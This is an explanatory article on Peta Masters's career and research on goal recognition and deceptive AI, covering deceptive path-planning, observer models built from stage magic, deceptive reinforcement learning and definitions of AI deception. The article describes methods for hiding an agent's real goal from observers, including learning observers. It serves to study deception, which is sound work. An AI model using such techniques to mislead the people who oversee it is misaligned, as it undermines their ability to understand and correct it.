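# Peta Masters: a research career in goal recognition and deceptive AI

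## Career and the problem of goal recognition

Peta Masters is a computer scientist at King's College London who works on goal recognition and on deception in artificial intelligence. Goal recognition means working out the goal of an agent (a person, a robot or a program) from its actions. The two topics are connected because an agent that understands how an observer reasons can choose actions that mislead the observer. Throughout her work, Masters has studied what an observer will conclude from an agent's actions. Her doctoral research answered this question for an observer who reasons from the cost of routes. At the University of Melbourne she turned to observers who make human mistakes, and at King's she has been working towards a system that can detect when someone is exploiting those mistakes.

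### Posts and collaborators

Masters came to academia late. In a statement for a board election, she recalls working for years as an actor and writer before becoming interested in AI and deciding to take part in its development rather than watch from outside. She entered academia by studying through Open Universities Australia, which offers distance courses taught by Australian universities.

She then did a doctorate in computer science at RMIT University in Melbourne, under Sebastian Sardina and Lin Padgham. (Masters's statement has "Liz" Padgham, probably by mistake, since IFAAMAS, the foundation whose board Masters hoped to join, lists an RMIT academic called Lin.) Her thesis is titled *Goal Recognition and Deception in Path-Planning*. Path-planning is the search for a route across a map. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) date the thesis to 2019 in *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive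 Path-Planning*.

Sardina was Masters's main collaborator in those years. *Peta Masters*, an entry in the online computer science bibliography dblp, lists five papers by Masters from 2017 to 2019, all with Sardina as the only co-author. The first won a best student paper award in 2017. A sixth joint paper, on agents that behave irrationally, came out in 2021.

Her first post-doctoral job, at the University of Melbourne, was on deceptive AI in the context of magic. Wally Smith, a psychologist and amateur magician, directed the project, and the computer scientist Liz Sonenberg also worked on it, according to *Core Team*, the staff page of HIDE Lab, a research group Masters now belongs to. Masters, Smith and Michael Kirley wrote the papers that model a fallible observer. Masters's biographies give no dates for the job, but it presumably fell between her thesis and her arrival at King's in 2022,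 and the papers with Smith and Kirley appeared in 2021.

Two more co-authors first appear in Masters's publications that year. Tim Miller co-wrote a paper on deception in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Mor Vered wrote with Masters about the unstated assumptions in goal recognition, and dblp lists later joint papers on deceptive planning in 2023 and deceptive explanations in 2025.

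Masters then moved to King's College London and worked at the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub from 2022 to 2024, according to her King's staff profile, *Peta Masters*. The hub was part of a British research programme on machines that act without step-by-step human control. Her work there turned to what she calls "the flipside of the problem": why people come to trust such systems, "even when they probably shouldn't".

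Masters then received a UK Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering. The scheme supports unclassified basic research of interest to the intelligence, security and defence communities. The Academy lists the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the participating bodies, and members of the intelligence community choose the research topics each year. The Academy's *UK IC Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2024* describes Masters's project, which aims to uncover the motive behind deceptive behaviour.

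It is unclear whether the fellowship has ended. King's College London calls it a two-year award and lists Masters's job title as "UK Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellow", but neither King's nor the Royal Academy of Engineering gives a start date. The Academy's *Eligibility criteria* set a deadline of 23 April 2024 for that year's applicants, so a two-year award from that round would be at or near its end by late 2026. The latest dated record of Masters at King's is *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, March 2026), which lists the college as her address.

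Stefan Sarkadi, the second author of that paper, was Masters's most important collaborator at King's. His doctoral thesis there was titled "Deception". *Stefan Sarkadi*, a profile from REPHRAIN, a British research centre on online harms, describes the thesis as the first full computational treatment of deception in AI. Sarkadi has since moved to the University of Lincoln, where he leads the HIDE Lab with Masters as a co-investigator.

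### Workshops, an edited volume and a board candidacy

Masters worked with Sarkadi before she took up the King's post. With Ben Wright, they organised the second International Workshop on Deceptive AI on 19 August 2021, as part of IJCAI, one of the large general AI conferences. The workshop was nominally in Montreal but was held online because of the pandemic. Sarkadi had helped run the first workshop in Santiago de Compostela a year earlier.

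Springer published the proceedings of both in one book, *Deceptive AI* (2021), edited by Sarkadi, Wright, Masters and Peter McBurney of King's. According to the HIDE Lab's publication list, Masters also co-wrote the opening paper, *Characterising deception in AI*, a survey with Smith, Sonenberg and Kirley. The book brought the Melbourne group together with the people she would soon work with in London.

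Her other regular commitment has been to AAMAS, the annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, where her first paper appeared in 2017. At that conference she won both the paper award and the prize for best student volunteer, and she says she does not know which she values more. She also says she has spent three years co-organising its workshops on Rebellion and Disobedience of Artificial Agents (RAD-AI), formerly called "Rebel Agents". She has also been tutorial co-chair at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning.

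Masters cited those activities in a statement seeking election to the board of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), the non-profit that sponsors AAMAS. The board has 27 members who serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years. IFAAMAS took nominations from 8 January to 5 February 2026 and scheduled the vote for March. Masters's statement is undated, but it mentions the fellowship, which suggests she wrote it for the 2026 election rather than the one in 2024.

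As a candidate in the IFAAMAS election, Masters asked whether the conference could go to Africa or India, and proposed bringing separate branches of AI research closer together. She also wanted more room in the programme, perhaps through new tracks, for the public's worries about AI, including safety, misinformation and discrimination. IFAAMAS has since declared the election over, but it is not certain whether she won a seat.

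### Goal recognition

Suppose someone walks out of a railway station in a town of square blocks while an observer watches from an upstairs window. The walker could be heading for either a museum six blocks north and four blocks east of the station, or a swimming pool six blocks north and four blocks west. Each is a ten-block walk.

The walker goes three blocks north. The observer has learned nothing about the destination, because those three blocks lie on a shortest route to both places. The walker then goes two blocks east. The museum is now five blocks away and the pool is nine. Counting the five blocks already walked, the trip to the museum would still total ten blocks, while the trip to the pool would total fourteen. Most people at the window would now say that the walker is going to the museum.

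Xu, Zeng and colleagues define the general problem in five parts: a road network, a starting point, a set of possible goals, a sequence of observations, and the probability of each goal before the agent moves. The agent is pursuing one of the possible goals, called the real goal. The others are called bogus goals, which the observer thinks the agent might be pursuing. The observer, which may be a person or a program, must form a belief about which goal is real.

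Goal recognition also applies to settings other than street maps. In the closely related problem of plan recognition, the observer tries to identify the agent's whole course of action. David Albrecht, Ingrid Zukerman and Ann Nicholson applied plan recognition to players of an adventure game in 1998, and Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman applied it to intrusions into computer networks in 2001.

Early programs of this kind relied on a library of plans. Henry Kautz and James Allen, in *Generalized Plan Recognition* (1986), started from a hierarchy of known activities, each with its component steps. Their method works up from the observed steps to the smallest set of activities that would explain them all. If someone boils water and chops tomatoes, one pasta dish is a better explanation than two unrelated meals. Other researchers later added probabilities so that a program could rank explanations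 that all fitted the observations.

A plan library works well where people follow recipes, but it suits the walker poorly because there are so many possible routes. There are 210 shortest routes from the station to the museum and another 210 to the pool, not counting detours. If the museum were ten blocks north and ten blocks east of the station, there would be 184,756. Someone also has to write the library, and the program cannot recognize a plan that the writer left out.

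Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner found a way to do without one. In *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) they used a planner, a program that is given a description of the available actions and searches for a sequence of them leading from a starting state to a goal. The optimal cost is the lowest cost of any such sequence, which for the walker is the number of blocks on the shortest route. Planners are normally used to decide what an agent should do next, but Ramírez and Geffner ran theirs on behalf of the observer, once for each possible goal, and checked whether the observed actions could belong to a plan of optimal cost. This test rules out the pool but keeps the museum as a possible goal.

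This test is harsh, since a single wasted step eliminates a goal. Their next paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), softened it. For each goal, the planner finds the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and of the lowest-cost plan that does not. Both costs are ten for the museum, but for the pool they are fourteen and ten. The more the observed actions add to the cost of reaching a goal, the less probable that goal becomes, but it is never ruled out entirely. The observer also considers how likely each goal was to begin with, so a walker with a rolled-up towel might still be heading for the pool.

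This method does not require anyone to foresee the agent's behaviour, but the observer must know the possible actions, their costs and the possible goals. Computation replaces the work of writing a library. The planner must solve two problems for every goal, and planning problems can be very slow to solve. Masters's doctoral research begins from this kind of cost-based observer.

The method also depends on the rationality assumption, which is that an observed agent takes the most efficient way to its goal, or nearly so. Without this assumption, going two blocks east would be no evidence against the pool as the goal. Some evidence suggests that people make the same assumption about one another. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed volunteers animations of a figure moving among possible destinations and asked them to judge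 where it was going. A model that assumed a roughly rational agent came close to the volunteers' answers.

Real walkers often break the assumption. They get lost, stop to post a letter, or don't know that a street is closed. "Rational" also has a narrow meaning here. Someone who takes a longer route to stay in the shade may be behaving sensibly but will look irrational to an observer who counts only blocks, so the observer has to judge routes by the same measure as the agent.

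A walker who knows about the window and is going to the pool may want to hide that from the observer. The walker could go all six blocks north before turning west. This is still a shortest route, and the observer can't tell which of the two destinations is the goal until the turn. Alternatively, the walker could make the two-block detour east, which adds four blocks to the journey and persuades the observer for a time that the museum is the goal. The detour works only because the observer expects people not to waste steps.

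## Doctoral research at RMIT: inferring a destination and concealing it

### Recognising a destination from one location

The observer that Ramírez and Geffner described in 2010 has to solve two planning problems for every possible goal, and solve them again whenever the agent moves. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) showed that an observer watching someone cross a map can reach almost the same conclusions with much less work. The paper was one of seven nominees for the paper awards at AAMAS 2017. It won the Pragnesh Jay Modi Best Student Paper Award, which the organisers gave to the best remaining nominee with a student as lead author after choosing the best paper.

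The computationally demanding part of Ramírez and Geffner's method is finding the lowest-cost plan that does not include all the observed actions. A standard route-finder can plan a route through a list of places but has no built-in way to plan one that misses at least one of them. Masters and Sardina replaced the cost of that plan with the optimal cost from the start to the goal. This usually changes nothing. If the agent has wasted some steps, the lowest-cost route to the goal cannot be the one the observer saw, so the two costs are equal. They are also equal if the agent has wasted no steps but could have taken another route of the same length.

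Masters and Sardina then removed the agent's history. Take the walker from the railway station, now at the corner five blocks from the museum and nine from the pool. The cost difference is 0 for the museum and 4 for the pool, since only the trip to the pool has grown, from 10 blocks to 14. Now suppose the walker had wandered for 25 blocks before reaching the same corner. The trips would cost 30 and 34, and the cost differences would be 20 and 24. The pool is still 4 worse than the museum. Blocks already walked add the same amount to every goal, so they can't change the order of the goals, and the formula can leave them out:

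cost difference = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

Here s is the start, n is the agent's current location, g is a possible goal, and optc is the optimal cost between two places. At the corner, the cost difference is 5 − 10 = −5 for the museum and 9 − 10 = −1 for the pool, again 4 apart. The museum's is lower, so it is the more probable goal.

An observer who knows the entrances and possible destinations can therefore rank the goals for every spot on the map before anyone arrives. Masters and Sardina call the result a heat map. Airport guards worried about one boarding gate could watch only the places where that gate is the most probable destination, instead of following people around the terminal.

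The simplified cost difference differs from Ramírez and Geffner's only when every shortest route to a goal passes through the observed locations. Suppose an agent on a grid walks due north, with one possible goal straight ahead and two others to the sides. The only shortest route to the goal ahead costs 10, and avoiding the observed locations would raise that to 12. The original formula gives this goal a cost difference of −2 and the other two 0, so it favours the goal ahead. The simplified formula rates all three equally.

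Ramírez and Geffner had used this example to reject the simpler formula, because the goal ahead predicts the northward steps better than the others do. Masters and Sardina replied that the original formula does not follow that reasoning consistently, since it rates a goal with two shortest routes the same as one with 3,003. The effect was also small. When they built the example by hand, the goal ahead got a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each. The case never arose in their randomly generated tests.

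Masters and Sardina returned to this exception in a longer journal article, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), and acknowledged that it is routine on transport networks. Their example is a passenger who boards a Circle line train at Edgware Road in London and is still on it at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line. The original formula makes King's Cross the most probable destination, because going round the other way would lengthen that journey the most. The simplified formula gives a three-way tie. Masters and Sardina suggest that the right answer may depend on the application. The tie seems at least as sensible, since a passenger for Liverpool Street has to pass through Great Portland Street too.

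The 2017 tests used 990 problems on maps from the video game StarCraft and on layouts of connected rooms. In the rooms, when agents took slightly wasteful routes, the original formula took 14 to 35 seconds per problem. The first simplification, dropping the "avoid the observations" plan, cut this to 2.4 to 6.8 seconds. The second, the location-only formula, took 2.4 to 3.2 seconds. Most of the speedup in these tests therefore came from the first simplification, and the main benefit of the second is that an observer can do the work in advance. The authors had to modify a standard route-finder to run the original formula, so the size of the gap also depends partly on their own code.

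The location-only formula always ranked the original's most probable goal first or tied for first, but its probabilities matched exactly in only 24 to 37 per cent of the room problems. Masters and Sardina at first blamed a loss of numerical precision. Two years later, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019), they traced the mismatch to how Ramírez and Geffner turn cost differences into probabilities. Each goal with cost difference d gets a score of 1/(1 + e^d), and the scores are scaled to add up to one. For the walker, cost differences of 0 and 4 give the museum a probability of 0.97, but −5 and −1 give it only 0.58, although the gap is the same. A plain exponential score, e^(−d), gives 0.98 in both cases.

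The journal article also extends the method from grids to continuous space and reports new tests, in which the original formula often exceeded a three-minute limit in the room layouts. The first simplification also applies directly to planning problems other than navigation, but the location-only formula applies to them only if one observation reveals everything that matters about the agent's situation. Masters and Sardina give the example of a car that sets off with ten litres of petrol. One possible destination needs eight litres and the other twelve, so a driver heading for the second must stop for petrol. If an observer sees the car after the point where it would have refuelled, the cost of reaching the observed location depends on the destination, so it no longer cancels out.

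### Planning a deceptive path

On the project page *Goal-Intention Recognition*, Sardina calls deception the "dual problem" of recognition. If an observer can use a formula to calculate which goal looks most probable from each place, an agent can use the same formula to stay in places where its real goal doesn't look the most probable. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy needs a route that hides its destination for as long as possible.

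They call a step truthful if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other goal. Any other step is deceptive, even if it only leaves the real goal tied with another. They adapt two terms from the general theory of deception developed by Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell. Simulation means showing something false, which happens when a bogus goal is more probable than the real one. Dissimulation means hiding something true, which happens when the real goal is no more probable than some bogus goal. Simulation therefore always includes dissimulation. If the walker is really going to the pool, the detour east towards the museum is simulation, while walking due north keeps the two goals tied and is dissimulation alone. Successful simulation sends the assassin to the wrong place, but with dissimulation alone the assassin has to guess and may guess correctly.

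Every path eventually becomes truthful, because the observer sees where it ends. The last deceptive point is the last place on the path where the real goal is not the single most probable one. A deceiver wants this point to come late. Masters and Sardina measure how late it comes by path completion, which is the optimal cost from the start to the real goal minus the optimal cost from the current place to the real goal. At the last deceptive point, this is how much of the necessary journey the agent has covered deceptively. Counting steps would be a poor measure, because an agent could circle a bogus goal for hours without getting any closer to the real one.

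The layout of the map limits how close an agent can get to its real goal while still deceiving an observer. Each goal has a radius of maximum probability, a distance measured in path cost within which that goal is always the most probable, whatever route the agent took. The last deceptive point on a path therefore cannot lie inside the real goal's radius.

Suppose the town has a library instead of a museum, one block west and eleven north of the station, and the walker is going to the pool. The pool is 10 blocks from the station, the library is 12, and they are 8 blocks apart. The radius around the pool is then (8 + 10 − 12)/2 = 3, so the walker can cover at most 7 of the 10 blocks deceptively.

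The formula comes from finding the tipping point between the two goals, which lies on a shortest route from the pool to the library, three blocks from the pool and five from the library. The cost differences there are 3 − 10 = −7 for the pool and 5 − 12 = −7 for the library, so the goals are equally probable. Any closer to the pool, the pool is more probable. For example, two blocks from the pool, the library must be at least six blocks away, so the cost differences are −8 for the pool and −6 or more for the library.

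In general, let a be the optimal cost from the start to the real goal, b the optimal cost from the start to the bogus goal, and c the optimal cost between the goals. At a tipping point r away from the real goal, r − a = (c − r) − b, which gives r = (c + a − b)/2. If there are several bogus goals, the smallest r applies. A grid may have no location exactly at the tipping point, in which case the formula gives a lower limit for the radius.

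The walker can reach this tipping point by a short route or a long one. Going six blocks north and one west keeps the pool and the library tied at every step and is still part of a shortest route to the pool. Going to the library and then back makes the whole trip 20 blocks, 17 of them deceptive. On both routes, only the last three blocks give away the destination, so the path completion at the last deceptive point is the same. In the paper's terms, the trip to the library is "deceiving longer" but not "deceiving further".

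The journal article describes two extreme cases. If the real goal lies on a shortest route to a bogus goal, the radius is zero, because the agent could always be continuing to the bogus goal. If the start lies directly between the two goals, the radius is the full distance from the start to the real goal, and the agent's first step reveals its goal.

Masters and Sardina tested four deceptive strategies on 50 game-map problems, each with three added bogus goals. The simplest goes to a bogus goal first. Two others take a short route through the tipping point, and one of these veers towards the bogus goal where there is a choice of route. The fourth searches for the shortest route that reaches the tipping point without any truthful steps.

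| Route | Average cost | Paths deceptive halfway to the radius | Paths deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Bogus goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Through the tipping point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Through the tipping point, leaning towards the bogus goal | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| No truthful steps before the radius | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

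Fully deceptive paths were about 15 per cent longer than an ordinary shortest path, while paths that visited a bogus goal first were 74 per cent longer. Generating the shorter deceptive route took about a thousand times as long, because the program calculated probabilities at each location as it searched. Masters and Sardina expected that preparing a heat map in advance would eliminate most of the extra computing time.

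The same model of the observer both guided the planning and judged the results, so the perfect scores in the table are less impressive than they look. The costs are more informative. No people watched the paths, and Masters and Sardina expected a person to be harder to fool in at least one way. Someone who sees the walker reach the library and keep going will rule it out, but the cost-based observer will rate the library above the pool for another four blocks, because the visit is part of the history that cancels out.

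### Erratic agents and observers who learn

Masters and Sardina acknowledged two limits of this work. Their observer is naive, meaning it does not expect deception, and it relies on the rationality assumption. They thought this was reasonable for a first encounter, but expected an observer that met the same agent repeatedly to adapt.

Masters and Sardina took up the rationality assumption in their 2019 work on irrational agents. An observer should become less confident as an agent wastes more steps, but they found that Ramírez and Geffner's formula can make the observer more confident. In one example with three goals, an agent walks efficiently towards one of them and then walks in loops, returning each time to the same spot. At one setting of the formula, the probability of the leading goal rises from 0.42 on the first visit to 0.48 on the tenth. They found a different fault in a formula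 by Mor Vered, Gal Kaminka and Sivan Biham, which gave the most distant goal a higher probability as the agent wasted more steps.

For each goal, Vered and her colleagues' formula divides the optimal cost from the start by the cost of the cheapest route that includes the observations. Masters and Sardina use the highest of these ratios as their rationality measure. It equals 1 if the agent's steps fit a shortest route to at least one goal, and it falls as the agent takes steps that are wasted whichever goal it has. Their new formula uses an exponential score and multiplies each cost difference by the rationality measure raised to a chosen power, so the probabilities are closer together when the measure is low.

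If a walker goes straight to the corner near the museum, the measure is 10/10 = 1, and the museum has a probability of 0.98. If the walker wanders for 25 blocks first, the measure is 10/30, or one third. With a power of 2, the value used in the paper's examples, the museum's probability drops to 0.61. In the looping example, the leading goal's probability fell from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, barely above an even split among three goals.

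The new formula changes the observer's confidence but never the ranking of the goals. Masters and Sardina suggest that a system could flag possible deception when confidence drops below some level. That would catch wasteful deception but miss the efficient kind. The walker who goes six blocks north and one west on the way to the pool has a rationality measure of 1 throughout, and the walker who visits the library first has a measure of 1 until turning back. An observer also cannot tell from a low measure whether the agent is being deceptive or is lost. Masters and Sardina did not settle how an observer should regain confidence if the agent starts behaving sensibly again. They returned to the subject in *Expecting the unexpected* (2021), published in the journal Artificial Intelligence.

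Some evidence suggests that people rely on efficiency less than these models do. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* (2021) cites experiments by Berkovitz in which people often recognised a goal quickly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones.

Other researchers have since extended deceptive path-planning. The 2017 paper defined the size of the deception at each step but did not plan for it, and Xu, Zeng and colleagues worked on planning for it in 2020. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) credit Masters and Sardina with formalising the problem. The 2026 planner looks only a few steps ahead at a time, so it can change its goals or level of deception along the way, and it can coordinate several agents. It still assumes a passive observer who expects shortest paths.

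In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), Cao, Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the observer never learns. In their experiments, an agent crosses a grid 400 times, and a neural network predicts its destination from roughly the first half of each path. The network then updates on the whole path and the true goal. One of the methods they tested was the reinforcement-learning approach that Masters published with Tim Miller and others in 2021. It deceived the network well at first but soon lost its effect, because its routes hardly changed.

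Cao and colleagues built an agent that adjusts its behaviour after every trip and also tries to anticipate how the observer will learn. Over the 400 trips, it kept the probability of its real goal lower than any other method, though its paths were slightly longer. It also did better on a measure from Masters and Sardina, the number of steps left after the last deceptive point. However, the agent sees the observer's prediction after each trip, which a real adversary would be unlikely to share.

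## Research at Melbourne: observers who can be fooled

At the University of Melbourne, Masters began to model fallible observers. The cost-based observer in Masters's doctoral work sees every step, forgets nothing and applies its formula correctly. A real person at the upstairs window might look away as the walker turns east, or decide early that the museum is the goal and stop paying attention.

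The project she joined ran from 2018 to 2020 with funding from the Australian Research Council, according to the University of Melbourne's *Deceptive AI* page. Its team of computer scientists, psychologists and magicians planned to formalise the techniques of stage magic, build them into software agents, and test those agents against people in computer games.

### Two questions in one

An airport guard tries to work out where a passenger is going, while a deceiver tries to predict where the guard will think the passenger is going. Researchers had generally used the same models for both tasks. One calculation answers both questions if the guard reasons perfectly, but the answers can differ once the guard can make mistakes.

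In *What's the Context?* (2021), Masters and Vered treat this as one of many confusions that arise because researchers leave their assumptions unstated. They identify 20 assumptions in the work of regular contributors to the field. For example, many papers assume that all goals are equally probable at the start. But if the observer gives the museum a probability of 0.98 when the walker reaches the corner, papers often don't specify whether the next calculation starts from 0.98 or goes back to 0.5.

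The word "noise" causes similar trouble. Some authors use it for events that never happened, such as a false reading from a faulty camera, while others use it for inefficient steps the agent took. A researcher who has dealt with one may wrongly believe their system can handle both. "Full observability" is ambiguous too, since an observer with a clear view of everything may still forget some of it.

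Masters and Vered also argue that stating an assumption helps research by showing others what to work on. For instance, Sarah Keren and her colleagues repeatedly noted that their method required actions whose outcomes were certain, and another group later removed that requirement. A few such cases make the argument plausible, but Masters and Vered don't check how often researchers removed limitations that nobody had mentioned. They do identify one large gap, as they knew of no deceptive system based on model-based goal recognition whose observer expected deception.

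### Extended goal recognition

In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) built a separate model for deceivers. It estimates which goal a fallible observer will think an agent is pursuing, whether or not the observer is correct. The modelled observer has limited attention, a fading memory and a tendency to stick with an existing belief.

In the model, several events may happen at once, but the observer registers only the one with the highest product of magnitude and relevance. Magnitude is how strongly an event attracts notice, so an explosion has more than a firework, and a firework more than a cough. Relevance is how well the event would fit, together with what the observer already remembers, into an efficient route to some goal. This definition reuses the rationality measure from Masters's work with Sardina. A deceiver can therefore hide a step behind a simultaneous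 event that is more noticeable or seems to make more sense.

Each remembered event loses a fixed proportion of its magnitude at every step, and the observer forgets the event once its magnitude falls below a threshold. The observer usually forgets the oldest events first, including the starting point. An observer who forgets that the walker came from the station will calculate every cost from the wrong place.

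The model then updates the probability of each goal:

new probability of g ∝ e^(−β × cost difference of g) × previous probability of g

The cost difference covers the path that the observer remembers. The symbol β stands for confidence, which depends on whether the latest observation fits the goal the observer already favours:

β = e^(a − b − c)

Here a is the optimal cost of reaching the favoured goal from the previous location, b is the optimal cost of reaching it from the new location, and c is the optimal cost of moving between the two locations. Suppose the observer favours the museum and the walker goes two blocks east, which reduces the distance to the museum from seven blocks to five. Confidence is e^(7 − 5 − 2) = 1. If the walker then goes two blocks back west, confidence falls to e^(5 − 7 − 2), or about 0.02.

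Low confidence protects a belief because β multiplies the cost differences, so when β is close to zero, new evidence hardly changes anything. The model produces confirmation bias by counting evidence that fits the favoured goal in full and giving little weight to evidence against it.

In one worked example, an agent on a grid zigzags towards goal 3 and goal 1 in turn, then reaches goal 2. Masters and colleagues compared the extended model with a standard one that has a fixed β of 0.1 and resets to equal probabilities before each calculation.

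| Observation | Standard: goal 2 (real) | Standard: goal 3 (bogus) | Extended: goal 2 (real) | Extended: goal 3 (bogus) | Confidence in extended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| At goal 2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.008 |

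The fifth observation fits goal 3 perfectly, and after that the extended observer's probabilities hardly change. It still gives goal 3 a probability of 0.96 when the agent has arrived at goal 2. The earlier observer always identified the real goal within the radius of maximum probability, but the extended observer can still be deceived there.

The changing confidence causes most of the effect in this case. If the observer carried its beliefs forward but kept β at 0.1, goal 2 would finish slightly ahead, at 0.53 to 0.43. In another example, taken from Ramírez and Geffner, carrying beliefs forward alone left the wrong goal ahead after the agent had arrived.

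Masters and colleagues describe carrying beliefs forward as the proper way to use prior probabilities. However, their formula also recalculates the cost difference over the whole remembered path at every step, so it counts early evidence repeatedly. That would be a flaw in a program meant to reason correctly, but it may be an advantage in a model of a stubborn person, provided that people are stubborn in the same way.

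The paper gives worked examples but reports no experiment with people. It cites a 2016 study by Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in which volunteers ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too soon and held on to it. Masters and colleagues suggest that carrying beliefs forward could partly explain this, but they didn't fit their model to the volunteers' answers. The zigzag result looks too strong. Most people who saw an agent stop at goal 2 would probably give up on goal 3, but the formula has no special rule for arrival. The formula also measures evidence by wasted cost, even though Berkovitz's experiments, discussed in *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition*, suggest that people often don't.

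### Learning from a card trick

Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) returned to the model in a second paper, subtitled *Lessons from Magic*, which drew on nine tricks. Seven suggested rules for modelling an observer, and other researchers had already used the principles behind the remaining two.

Magicians are useful here because they can fool an audience that has bought tickets to be deceived, with actions that take place in full view. AI researchers had often assumed that a deceiver needs an observer who can't see everything and doesn't suspect anything.

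One of the nine is Dai Vernon's "Triumph". A spectator picks a card and returns it to the pack. The magician cuts the pack, turns one half face up and shuffles the two halves together. The audience now expects a jumble of face-up and face-down cards. The model represents that expectation as a high prior probability.

The magician then cuts the pack a few more times, and the audience glimpses a face-up card here and a face-down card there. Magicians call these "convincers". They are brief and carefully selected but look accidental, so the audience treats them as independent evidence. In the model, each glimpse fits what the observer already believes, so confidence stays high and the belief grows stronger. Finally the magician spreads the cards, and all are face down except the one the spectator chose.

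The trick shows that a deceiver can sustain a false story with a well-timed glimpse of something that fits it, rather than by continually inventing false events. Masters and colleagues used this idea in MindTrails, a two-player game that the Melbourne group designed around stage magic. Player A uses two shuttles to place coloured tokens on a grid and tries to link two fixed points, called anchors, with a trail of red tokens. Player B tries to work out which anchors Player A is linking and block the trail. The tokens lie face down once placed, but an empty shuttle briefly reveals the colour of any token it passes over. Player A can steer an empty shuttle over red tokens near the wrong anchors, as if by accident, to remind Player B of tokens they might otherwise have forgotten.

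The paper repeats most of the earlier formulas and makes some additions. One is based on the bullet catch, a trick in which a magician appears to catch a fired bullet in his mouth. He handles several props during the trick, always for an apparent reason, and the audience soon forgets them. Masters and colleagues therefore made the observer forget events faster if they seem irrelevant.

They also calculated the probabilities for two turns of a MindTrails game. The standard model gave the real pair of anchors 0.21 and the bogus pair 0.16, while the extended model gave the real pair 0.16 and the bogus pair 0.30. They acknowledge that this is only an illustration. The standard model had the true colour of every token, but they limited what the observer in the extended model noticed and remembered, so the difference between the models' results partly reflects their choices. They also suggest that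 the same mechanism helps explain why conspiracy theories survive contrary evidence. The analogy is reasonable, but they offer no data on conspiracy theorists.

### Misleading without intent

Magicians deceive on purpose, but it is less clear whether a machine that misleads people unintentionally is deceiving them. Masters, Smith, Sonenberg and Kirley took a broader view of deception in *Characterising deception in AI*, a survey for the first Deceptive AI workshop. They sorted research into five categories named after human behaviour: imitating, obfuscating, tricking, calculating and reframing.

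Philosophers usually define deception as deliberately causing or maintaining a false belief, a definition that is hard to apply to a program that may have no intentions. The survey instead defines an agent as deceptive if its behaviour "has the potential to mislead" (quoted in Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023, *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*).

A telephone assistant with a voice so natural that a caller takes it for a person fits the survey's "imitating" category. Under the philosophers' definition, the program has deceived nobody, although the company that built it may have. The program itself is deceptive under the survey's definition, whether or not it has intentions.

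The drawback is that the definition also covers accidents. A lost walker who wanders towards the museum on the way to the pool may mislead the observer as much as a cunning one. None of the five categories fits the lost walker well, and extended goal recognition, like the earlier model, can't distinguish between the two. The narrower idea of strategic deception excludes the lost walker because it requires deliberate action that serves some purpose, but applying it means finding out why the agent acted as it did.

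Later definitions, written with language models in mind, try to rule out accidents in other ways. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive only if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Another survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), requires the outcome to benefit the system. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* keeps the broad category but divides it into misleading outputs that are by-products of training and those a model selects as a means to an end.

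### A test on people

The Melbourne group tested deceptive agents on people in one study, which did not use extended goal recognition. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), Masters and her co-authors moved from planning to reinforcement learning. The agent's goal is defined by its reward function, which determines how much reward each action earns, so the agent has to hide that function to keep its goal private. The agent starts with estimates of how much future reward each action would bring under the real goal and under each bogus goal. It doesn't need an explicit model of its surroundings.

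Liu and colleagues compared two ways of using those estimates. In their ambiguity model, the agent considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal, and chooses the one that leaves an observer most uncertain. It stops considering a bogus goal once heading there no longer makes sense, because otherwise it zigzags to keep every possibility open. Their irrationality model scores each action by combining its value for the real goal with how senseless the whole path would look for any goal. A weight, α, sets how much looking senseless counts.

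They ran both models on 40 path-planning maps and 10 maps from the game Pac-Man, against an observer that did not expect deception. They measured simulation as the probability of the leading bogus goal minus that of the real goal, averaged over the path. An honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguity model −0.16. The irrationality model scored −0.13 with α at 0.3 and −0.009 with α at 0.5 (the last agent appears as 0.6 in the statistics, apparently by mistake). A negative score means the real goal was ahead on average, so even the most deceptive agent only brought the two goals close to a tie. Some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity model produced the shortest deceptive paths.

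Liu and colleagues then recruited 69 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 38 partial paths, showing 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a journey, and estimated how likely each destination was. They were warned in the instructions that the agent might be hiding its destination.

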